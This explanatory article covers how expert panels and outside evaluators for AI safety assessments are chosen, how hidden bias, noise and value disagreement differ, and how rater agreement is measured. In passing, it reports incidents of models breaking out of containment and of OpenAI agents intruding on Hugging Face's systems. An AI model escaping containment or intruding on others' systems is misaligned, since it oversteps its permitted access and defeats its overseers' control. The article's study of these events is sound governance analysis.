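# Selecting diverse expert evaluators to reduce hidden bias in AI safety assessments

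## What do expert evaluators do in AI safety assessments, and what is hidden bias?

An AI safety assessment is an attempt to find out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Software does much of the work by putting thousands of questions to a model and marking the replies, but people still choose the questions, write the marking scheme, judge the hard cases and decide what the results mean. An *expert evaluator* is a person who brings trained or first-hand knowledge to that work, such as a virologist, a security engineer, or someone who has lived through the harm in question. The evaluators whose judgements count together in one assessment form a *panel*. Their judgements lead to a *verdict*, which may be a score, a ranking, a risk estimate, or a pass or fail.

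### Where judgement enters an assessment

A safety assessment measures only the harms that someone has chosen to test for. OpenAI had long tested new models for how they handle suicide and self-harm. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. Clinicians it consulted had endorsed its decision to focus on psychosis and mania.

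Judgement matters just as much in *red teaming*, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A red team finds only the failures that its members think of looking for. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Victoria Westerhoff, who directed Microsoft's AI red team, told a 2024 workshop that she works with colleagues from across the company and with outside experts on specific harms, because diverse testing needs diverse teams.

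Evaluators also rate a model's answers against a rubric, a written guide to what a good or bad answer contains. In the ChatGPT work, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

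Experts have no answers to rate when a harm has not happened yet, so assessors ask them for probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which participants see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The 272 participants covered 24 kinds of risk, and each rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, they gave an average probability of 21.5% for catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Saeri and colleagues warn that such figures summarise what experts believe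 and are not calibrated frequencies.

Developers also write reports arguing that their own systems are safe enough, and outsiders review those reports. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, found the argument weak. It objected to the small sample and coarse questions of an internal survey on model use, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. A reviewer who knew less about the model could reasonably have disagreed.

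Governments also draw on expert knowledge. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* mentions that Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant with a background in nuclear safety, has worked for the British government on AI evaluations. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government publishes, catalogues threats ranging from algorithmic bias to loss of human control. Compiling it requires judging which threats to include and how strong the evidence for each one is.

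### Hidden bias, noise and value disagreement

Competent people can reach different conclusions from the same material, or all reach the same wrong one. *Hidden bias* is a consistent tilt in judgement that the evaluator, or the whole panel, does not notice. *Noise* is random inconsistency between judgements of the same thing. *Value disagreement* is the difference in judgement that remains when evaluators agree on the facts but want different things from the system.

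An invented example illustrates the patterns. Four evaluators score three answers from a medical chatbot, from 0 (dangerous) to 10 (safe). They score each answer twice, some weeks apart, without looking at their earlier scores. The last column gives the score each answer would deserve once the facts were known.

| Answer about | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Evaluator D | Panel average | Correct score |
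|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller dose | 4, then 7 | 8, then 5 | 5, then 8 | 7, then 4 | 6, then 6 | 6 |
| Signs of a heart attack | 8, then 8 | 9, then 8 | 8, then 9 | 7, then 7 | 8, then 8 | 4 |
| User in distress | 2, then 2 | 3, then 2 | 9, then 9 | 8, then 9 | 5.5, then 5.5 | No single one |

On the painkiller dose, each evaluator's repeated scores differ about as much as the scores of different evaluators. This variation is noise, and the average score is correct. On the heart attack, the evaluators agree closely and barely change their scores when they repeat the rating, but their scores are four points too high. Without the last column, this row would look like the panel's best work. The error could arise if all four learned the warning signs from textbooks that describe mainly male patients, and the chatbot's answer would mislead many women.

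The scores for the distressed user split evenly and hardly change. A and B want the chatbot to send the user to a crisis line at once, while C and D want it to keep listening, though all four expect the same consequences from each response. The average of 5.5 matches nobody's opinion. It is also very close to the average of 6 for the painkiller dose, so a reader who saw only the averages would think both answers were equally mediocre.

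When a correct score exists, each rating is the sum of that score, the bias the panel shares, and the evaluator's own random error. Averaging the ratings leaves the shared bias unchanged but partly cancels the random errors. If those errors are independent, their typical size in the average of *n* ratings falls by a factor of √*n*, so four evaluators halve it and twelve cut it by about 70%.

Professionals' judgements of the same case can vary surprisingly widely, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls noise. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he recounts having about 50 specialist underwriters at an insurance company price the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters picked at random to differ by around 10%, but they differed by 50%, and nobody in the organisation had known. Kahneman expected that averaging the prices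 of twelve underwriters would remove the noise but leave the bias. He also warned that when members of a group share a bias, each grows more confident on seeing that the others agree. A larger panel doesn't help much with shared bias. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* similarly finds that averaging across a large crowd brings very large benefits when judgements are independent but very small ones when they are heavily correlated.

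Something similar to the heart attack row has happened in AI risk assessment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of them expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached that level within months of the survey. The mistake mattered because the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% in general but at 1.5% once AI had this ability. One badly missed forecast does not prove a consistent bias, although a second capability in the survey had probably also arrived earlier than forecast. The two groups had very different training but erred in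 the same direction, so pooling their forecasts would not have corrected the estimate.

Disagreement over values needs to be treated separately from noise, because noise presupposes a right answer. Olivier Sibony, Kahneman's co-author, defines noise as *unwanted* variability in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. If two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. But when two evaluators disagree about how directive a chatbot should be, neither has to be wrong. Saeri and colleagues make this distinction in their own results. They describe disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle settle it. More data would not settle disagreement about who should be responsible for the risk, which they describe as largely normative.

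Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, list three reasons why people who label AI outputs as safe or unsafe disagree: they make mistakes, the instructions are ambiguous, or they hold different values. Mistakes call for training and quality control, ambiguity for clearer wording, and differences in values for deliberation. A majority vote, the usual way to settle disagreements, treats all three the same. Oesterling and colleagues also concede that ambiguity and differences in values overlap. For example, a rule against offensive language leaves open whether quoting it in a lesson is allowed, and clarifying the rule requires a choice about values.

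*PluriHarms* (2026) likewise objects to treating disagreement about safety as noise to average out, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces consistent disagreements between psychiatrists to their different clinical frameworks. Small panels make it nearly impossible to tell a real difference in standards from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied a hate speech dataset with three raters per post, where a two-to-one split could mean that the raters applied different standards or that one of them misread the post. The paper suggests that averaging in AI safety tests presents value-laden judgements as facts, but it offers this as a hypothesis because it tested only one boundary in one dataset.

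Repeated ratings, as in the invented table, help to separate random differences from stable ones, but they do not show why a difference is stable. An evaluator may give low scores twice because of what they want from the chatbot, how they read the rubric, or how strict they are compared with their colleagues, a trait known as *rater severity*.

### What can tilt a judgement

Psychologists use the narrower term *implicit bias* for automatic associations between social groups and traits, which can affect how a person treats members of a group even if the person rejects the association. For example, an evaluator might trust a safety report less because its author has a foreign name. Hidden bias also covers professional habits, how a panel was assembled, and financial ties. These need not involve any attitude to a social group, and a test of implicit associations would miss them. Asking evaluators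 about their own biases is also a weak safeguard. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research in which people often could not report accurately how they had reached a decision and may have rationalised it afterwards.

Experts' professional habits can affect which harms they consider. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo ran a cash transfer programme that used machine learning on mobile phone records to determine eligibility. Experts in privacy and development worried about surveillance, consent, and whether someone could re-identify people in the data. In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, Kahn and Kohli (2024) describe researchers' interviews with people in rural villages, who worried about what a spouse, the household or the neighbours might learn. The experts' concern about surveillance was valid, but because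 of their training they had focused on governments and databases rather than on the people villagers lived among.

A panel's makeup can also bias its results. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public form where experts nominated themselves, and they acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Participants then rated only risks in their own specialities, which may worry them even more. This could have raised the catastrophe estimates. It's also possible that specialists worry more because they know more, but the study can't show whether this is so.

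A *conflict of interest* is a financial, career or personal stake that could sway an evaluator's judgement. It doesn't necessarily bias the evaluator, and it may be public. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and free use of their products. METR wrote in a disclosure quoted by NPR that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. The consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, and Bloomfield told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. METR's blunt review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report is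 some evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company and still criticise it, though one review can't show what the same people would have written without the ties.

### Kinds of diversity, and two reasons for seeking them

If a panel shares a bias because its members are alike, an obvious remedy is to choose members who differ. They can differ in several ways. *Demographic diversity* is variety in gender, ethnicity, age, region and similar traits. *Professional diversity* is variety in discipline, training, employer and school of thought. *Lived experience* is first-hand knowledge of a harm or a community, rather than professional study of it. Kahn and Kohli call people with such knowledge experiential experts and distinguish them from domain experts, who have formal training.

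A panel can be diverse in one respect and uniform in another. OpenAI drew its clinicians from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, a wide geographical spread but a narrow range of professions. The Delphi panel included people from academia, industry, government and civil society, but 68% of its members were men and 79% came from Europe or North America. Whether such a gap matters depends on the question. Kahn and Kohli compare the problem to designing an airliner, where passengers should have a say on comfort but not on structural safety. In Togo, researchers first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data and were met with blank stares. Villagers had plenty of answers when the researchers instead asked how people would feel if a spouse or the village saw their records.

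People who argue for varied panels tend to give one of two reasons. The first is that a mixed panel may be more accurate, because it may notice harms that a uniform one overlooks or make errors that cancel out. The second is legitimacy, the idea that people affected by an AI system have a claim to take part in judging it, whether or not they change the result. The Togo case can support either argument, and Kahn and Kohli make both. They warn that evaluations without the right experts can be misleading, and they ask who gets to decide what counts as a harm.

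The two reasons need different evidence. Showing that diversity improves accuracy requires comparing the verdicts of different panels with an outcome they were all trying to get right, such as the date on which a model passed the virology test. This method doesn't work for the distressed user in the table, because that case has no correct score. Evidence on legitimacy concerns the process: who took part, whether their objections could change the verdict, and whether the people affected consider the procedure fair. Kahn and Kohli show that villagers raised concerns the experts had missed, but they do not measure whether those concerns improved the programme's privacy protections or whether the villagers thought the process was fairer because they were asked.

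## How are evaluators and expert panels chosen today?

Governments and international bodies choose the members of public panels that advise on AI safety, while AI companies mostly choose the outsiders who test their models. Written rules cover some of these choices. They are strictest about facts an official can check on a form, such as a candidate's nationality and current employer, and do much less to prevent a panel whose members all think alike.

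### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The panel can warn the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, of risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It also advises on how to test and classify models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission appoints up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms after a public call.

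Nationality is the only trait for which the regulation sets numbers. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one national on the panel and may have no more than three. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60. The Commission may leave a country out if no applicant from there meets the criteria, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. It must also seek gender balance as far as possible and prefer the underrepresented gender when two candidates are equally qualified.

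The rules on professional diversity are looser. The regulation calls for experts from several disciplines, including people who know about fundamental rights and equality "as appropriate". Under the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. Most were technical, such as testing models' capabilities, protecting them from theft and measuring the computing power used in training, although one area included discrimination and risks to fundamental rights. Applicants also needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact. That would exclude most people who could offer only lived experience. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) had proposed proportionate representation of different fields, but the final text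 reserves no seats for any discipline. (The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.)

The national quotas drew criticism before the Commission had appointed anyone. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote that member states had pressed for guaranteed places because the regulation needed their approval. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job, and urged the Commission to use the exceptions. Zenner thought earlier EU expert groups had contained too many generalists far from the latest technology, and wanted specialists in the most advanced models, including independent evaluators and researchers in their twenties and thirties.

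The Future of Life Institute had defended the minimum of one national per country, arguing that it gives fair representation and, together with the cap of three, stops a few countries from dominating. It also pointed out that about half the seats would stay open to other qualified people, including some from outside Europe. The rule also has a practical justification, since national authorities can ask the panel for help with enforcement. These are mostly arguments about legitimacy, whereas Zenner's is about accuracy, so proof that the quotas reduce the panel's expertise would not settle whether every country should have a seat.

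The European Commission announced its choices in June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The list in its *AI Scientific Panel* includes members from all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway, but none from Liechtenstein. Seven countries have the maximum of three members. Eleven members are nationals of countries outside these 30 countries, one short of the limit, including two each from Canada, Britain and the United States. Zenner got some of the evaluators he wanted, such as Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, and Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. It's impossible to tell whether the quotas kept out stronger candidates without knowing whom the Commission turned down.

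A wide spread of nationalities can hide close professional ties. Five panel members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong or used to belong to the same Cambridge research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Each of the five has a different nationality. Only one of the three Italians lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*; the others are at Oxford and Cambridge. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Sharing a large network is a much looser tie than sharing a department, and close colleagues often disagree. But if the five from Cambridge had all picked up the same mistaken assumption at work, counting nationalities would still suggest five separate perspectives.

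A verdict may also depend on far fewer than the panel's 60 members. For each task, the European Commission may appoint one member as rapporteur, who leads the work, and two as contributors. It consults the chair and considers candidates' expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and any security concerns, but no diversity rule applies to the three. If the AI Office obtains confidential documents from a company for the task, only those three may see them. A formal warning to the AI Office needs a majority of the whole panel, so the other 57 members could have to vote on evidence they have not read. The regulation requires the panel's opinions to be published, except for trade secrets and similar material. It has no clause on publishing votes or minority views, and it leaves voting procedure to the panel's own rules.

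The AI Act scientific panel is too new for anyone to judge its verdicts. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members contributed questions when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke out of containment. In late November 2026 the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on topics such as cyber risk and harmful manipulation.

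#### Independence from AI companies

Panel members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban applies only from the date of application, so someone who had left an AI company the week before could apply, but they would have to declare that job. The European Commission's form covers jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, decision-making roles and research funding over the previous five years, as well as current investments. Applicants must also declare relevant circumstances of their spouse, children and parents. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints.

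The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, had asked the Commission to go further and eliminate conflicts of interest. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), it argued that AI companies had invested so heavily in universities and think tanks that the Commission could not manage these conflicts. It warned that companies could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing a recent European case about a medicine. The group suggested that experts with conflicts could join the separate Advisory Forum, where industry and civil society have seats.

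Zenner took nearly the opposite view. Many of the best researchers have had grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work from companies, and he thought this acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group. That works if the members' biases roughly cancel out, but ties to AI companies could easily bias most of the affected members in the same direction, leaving only the members without ties to offset them. However, excluding people with ties could deprive the panel of useful knowledge, because those who have tested a company's models under contract may know things about them that others don't.

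### The UN panel

The UN accepts company employees on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The nominees included a research leader at Google DeepMind and a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, according to the Slovak news agency SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. The EU's rules would bar both. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that all members would serve as private individuals, independent of any government, company or institution. Before the UN set up the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise: up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, and separate advisory councils for companies and civil society.

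According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats. Three UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and Unesco, reviewed them, the Inquirer reports, and Guterres then proposed 40 people for three-year terms. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that members come from all five UN regions and from academia, companies, civil society, governments and the technical community. The co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

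Guterres argued for the panel partly on grounds of legitimacy, saying it would let all countries engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). But involving states also led to objections that did not concern the nominees' scientific ability. The United States complained that the choice of members was "nontransparent". According to the United Nations summary of the debate, Ukraine abstained and objected to Russia's nominee, saying that the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank.

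The UN also left more to decide later than the EU did. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The founding document did not specify how the panel would choose its working methods. The UN's older scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states that decides such matters, including the policy on conflicts of interest. One drawback of a plenary is that it gives governments some control over the scientists. For example, governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line.

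Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had not shown that it was independent of either industry or states. The panel's first report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the researchers describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. The report gave no funding amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' individual interests. The researchers said that this was not evidence of capture, but noted that other bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the climate panel has a standing committee review confidential declarations.

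Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the report's content bears more directly on hidden bias. The report featured frontier AI and catastrophic risk prominently and covered the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth, which matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues argued that without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers could not tell whether this emphasis reflected the evidence or the panel's membership. They did not question those members' integrity. They also objected that the report relied heavily on data from AI developers even though it warned against developers' self-assessment.

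Readers also could not see how far the members disagreed. The report presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to publish competing positions with the evidence for each, explain how it handles minority views, and say how much agreement counts as consensus. They also proposed recusal rules and pooled funding, so that no government's money would be linked to a particular report. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

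In September 2026, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). Ties to a company's funder are less direct than a salary from the company, and the UN's acknowledgment doesn't show that they changed any finding. Still, the public learned of these ties from a newspaper, which strengthens the case for individual declarations of interest.

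That month the panel also published its first thematic brief, about an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief treated the incident mainly as a failure to align the model with human intentions. They saw it as a failure of security and oversight by the company, for which legal liability was the familiar remedy. They also questioned why the panel had chosen this case.

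The panel did address the company's role. Its brief attributed the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training and deployment, and discussed liability, though the panel thought causation and reasonable care would be hard to establish. The dispute is over emphasis, and probably arises partly because people who study AI systems and people who study institutions have different specialities. The critics have a professional viewpoint too. Testing whether the panel's makeup produced the emphasis would require giving the same incident to a panel with different members. The EU panel isn't a clean comparison, because Bengio sits on both and the EU panel has a different job. It helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about what they had changed in their safety and security practices, as one would expect of a panel attached to a regulator.

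Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which gives governments a more direct role in selection. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to its expert advisory panel. The nominees comment on drafts, but a separate group of independent researchers led by Bengio writes the report and has the final say on its content. The nominations therefore widen the range of people who can object to a draft, but they don't determine who writes it. They also let each government choose someone who shares its outlook.

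### Outside evaluators of companies' models

An AI company generally picks the outsiders who test its unreleased models, because only the company can grant access. It can also decide whether to invite them back, including both evaluators with business ties to the company, like Accenture, and those that rely on donors, like METR.

European regulators intend to judge developers' choices of evaluator. The AI Act and its code of practice give external evaluators a role in assessing the riskiest general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes how the AI Office plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators would need expertise in the relevant risk and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Developers would still choose their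 evaluators, but the AI Office would have grounds to discount the findings of a poorly qualified or dependent one. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal at a workshop in July 2026. The AI Office had selected them largely for their experience in evaluating models, so some may have helped to shape requirements that they will later have to meet.

The evaluators have also proposed rules of their own. In September 2026, after leading AI companies had called for outside organisations to work inside them, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of organisations that evaluate AI. The signatories set five conditions:

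- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
- Companies should bring in several organisations with differing viewpoints and areas of expertise, and should encourage them to report where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
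- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as privacy and security. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure even when they reach them.
- Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff.

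The second condition is the clearest demand for professional diversity in any of these schemes, and the only explicit request that companies allow disagreements to be made public. But the company decides which viewpoints to include, and every organisation must have deep technical expertise. A company could comply by inviting three organisations whose staff had trained together. The condition doesn't mention people with lived experience of a harm.

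The signatories hold different views about AI. They include Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against discrimination by AI systems, and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of far more powerful systems. Many of them run organisations that companies might embed, so they have a stake in the idea, though the conditions would bind them too. At least four, including Gleave and Brundage, also sit on the EU's scientific panel. All signed in a personal capacity, but some of the people calling for standards for evaluators also advise the regulator that plans to score evaluators.

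### The dispute over AEF-1

The signatories offered the AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that could become mandatory. The forum wrote it to set minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, and three nonprofit evaluators, METR, Transluce and SecureBio, were among the first to adopt it. Under AEF-1, the system's developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes held by the developer's competitors. A checklist covers whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

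Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in November 2026 that the forum's members were closely tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and people moving between jobs. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. In December, he reviewed it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) and found it full of gaps. He saw no sign that the standard, about 19 pages long, drew on the large literature about conflicts of interest in other fields.

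Bak-Coleman objected most strongly to the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the developer last month, finished a consulting contract with it or received a job offer from it can truthfully answer no to the checklist question. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR did disclose the talks in the disclosure section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. He also found that a former OpenAI employee had worked on a METR report covering OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the recent job.

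AEF-1 bars an evaluator from being controlled by the company whose system it evaluates, but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor, which might gain from a harsh verdict. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested the year before, would assess it from the inside. If Anthropic still held the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't specify whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American cardiology bodies apply a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. The September letter is also stricter than AEF-1 on this point, because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, although it might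 allow a minority investment.

Bak-Coleman invented a case to show how the gaps combine. A founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from the charity of the company's main investor. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. The EU's declaration form would reveal more because it covers five years of employment and research funding. But its definition of close family includes only spouses, children and parents, so the founder would disclose his sister's shares only if he recognised them as a conflict under the form's more general wording.

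Better disclosure forms can't solve every problem that Bak-Coleman raises. An evaluator who hopes for access to a company's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, and may have no payment or contract to declare. The letter's ban on retaliation is meant to help, but a company can stop inviting a critical evaluator and say that it wanted a new perspective. Donors pose a similar problem. An evaluator may take nothing from AI companies but be supported by a foundation that holds shares in them, and AEF-1 does not make the foundation's stake public. Bak-Coleman's examples show that a reader who relied on the checklist alone could miss ties that other fields would require people to declare, but none shows that an evaluator softened a finding.

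### Graders for the AI Safety Index

Some outside assessments need nothing from companies except answers to a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, which gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. The institute, which campaigns on AI safety, chooses the graders itself instead of leaving the choice to the companies. It invites mainly academics and specialists in AI governance, and gives them evidence it has collected about each company. In the summer 2025 edition, the institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so a middling grade could hide sharp disagreement among the experts.

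### How the arrangements compare

The AI Evaluator Forum's row below combines AEF-1 with its letter, neither of which binds a company that has not agreed to it.

| Body | Who selects | Diversity required or sought | What must be disclosed | Is dissent published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission, after a public call | One to three nationals per country; four-fifths from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway; gender balance where possible; several disciplines | Five years of jobs, consulting and research funding; current investments; relevant family circumstances | The regulation does not require it |
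| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General proposes; General Assembly appoints | Members from all five UN regions and several sectors | First report named funders but gave no amounts or individual declarations | First report noted only that no member endorsed every point |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; the chair leads a separate writing group | Advisers from about 30 countries | The report lists contributors and their affiliations | The text describes disagreements among experts, mostly without names |
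| Company evaluators under the AI Evaluator Forum's terms | The AI company | Several organisations with differing viewpoints and expertise | Potential conflicts, including current jobs with the developer or direct competitors, and competitors' equity stakes | The letter asks companies to allow and encourage it |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Expertise in both AI research and governance | Graders' names and affiliations | No; individual grades are confidential |

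## How far do experts agree, and does their background explain the differences?

Choosing panel members from different countries or disciplines can change the panel's verdicts only if people from different backgrounds judge differently. In studies where experts evaluated the same AI outputs, agreement ranged from near-perfect to little better than chance, depending largely on what they had to judge. The reasons experts differ are harder to establish, because most studies have only a handful of raters or recruit people who already care about the subject.

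### Measuring agreement

*Inter-rater reliability* is how closely different evaluators agree when judging the same material. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two evaluators agree, but chance alone can make that percentage high. Suppose two reviewers each mark a random 90% of answers safe without reading them. Both will mark 81% of the answers safe and 1% unsafe, so they will agree on 82%.

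Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. For two evaluators who sort the same cases into categories, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching judgements and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as with the two careless reviewers.

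In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the author labelled 54 AI answers for safety risk, and a language model then did the same. Their labels matched 72.2% of the time, less than the 79.6% that would have matched if the model had given every answer the author's most common label. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.14, and the model matched none of the author's 11 labels that marked a risk.

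Cohen's kappa works only for two fixed evaluators, and its basic form treats every mismatch as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of evaluators, missing ratings and numerical scales. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 can count for much more than one between 4 and 5. Krippendorff advised researchers to require at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes at least 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a developer may release a system.

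Alpha falls below zero when ratings of the same answer differ more than randomly paired ratings do. This can happen purely because one evaluator is stricter, even if the evaluators don't rank the answers in opposite orders. If one evaluator gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, their ratings of each answer differ by two points. But about half of all randomly paired ratings come from the same evaluator and match exactly, so alpha is close to −1.

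The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is designed for numerical scores. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers themselves:

ICC = *A* / (*A* + *R* + *E*)

*A* is the variance between answers. *R* is the variance caused by some evaluators being stricter than others on every answer. *E* is the remaining variance, including noise and one evaluator's reaction to one answer. Averaging the scores of *k* evaluators divides both *R* and *E* by *k*, so the average is more reliable than a single score. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

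The ICC can be low even when evaluators nearly agree. If the answers are all of similar quality, *A* is small and even slight disagreements will outweigh it. Evaluators can also be highly reliable and still wrong, as the invented scores for the heart attack answer showed.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

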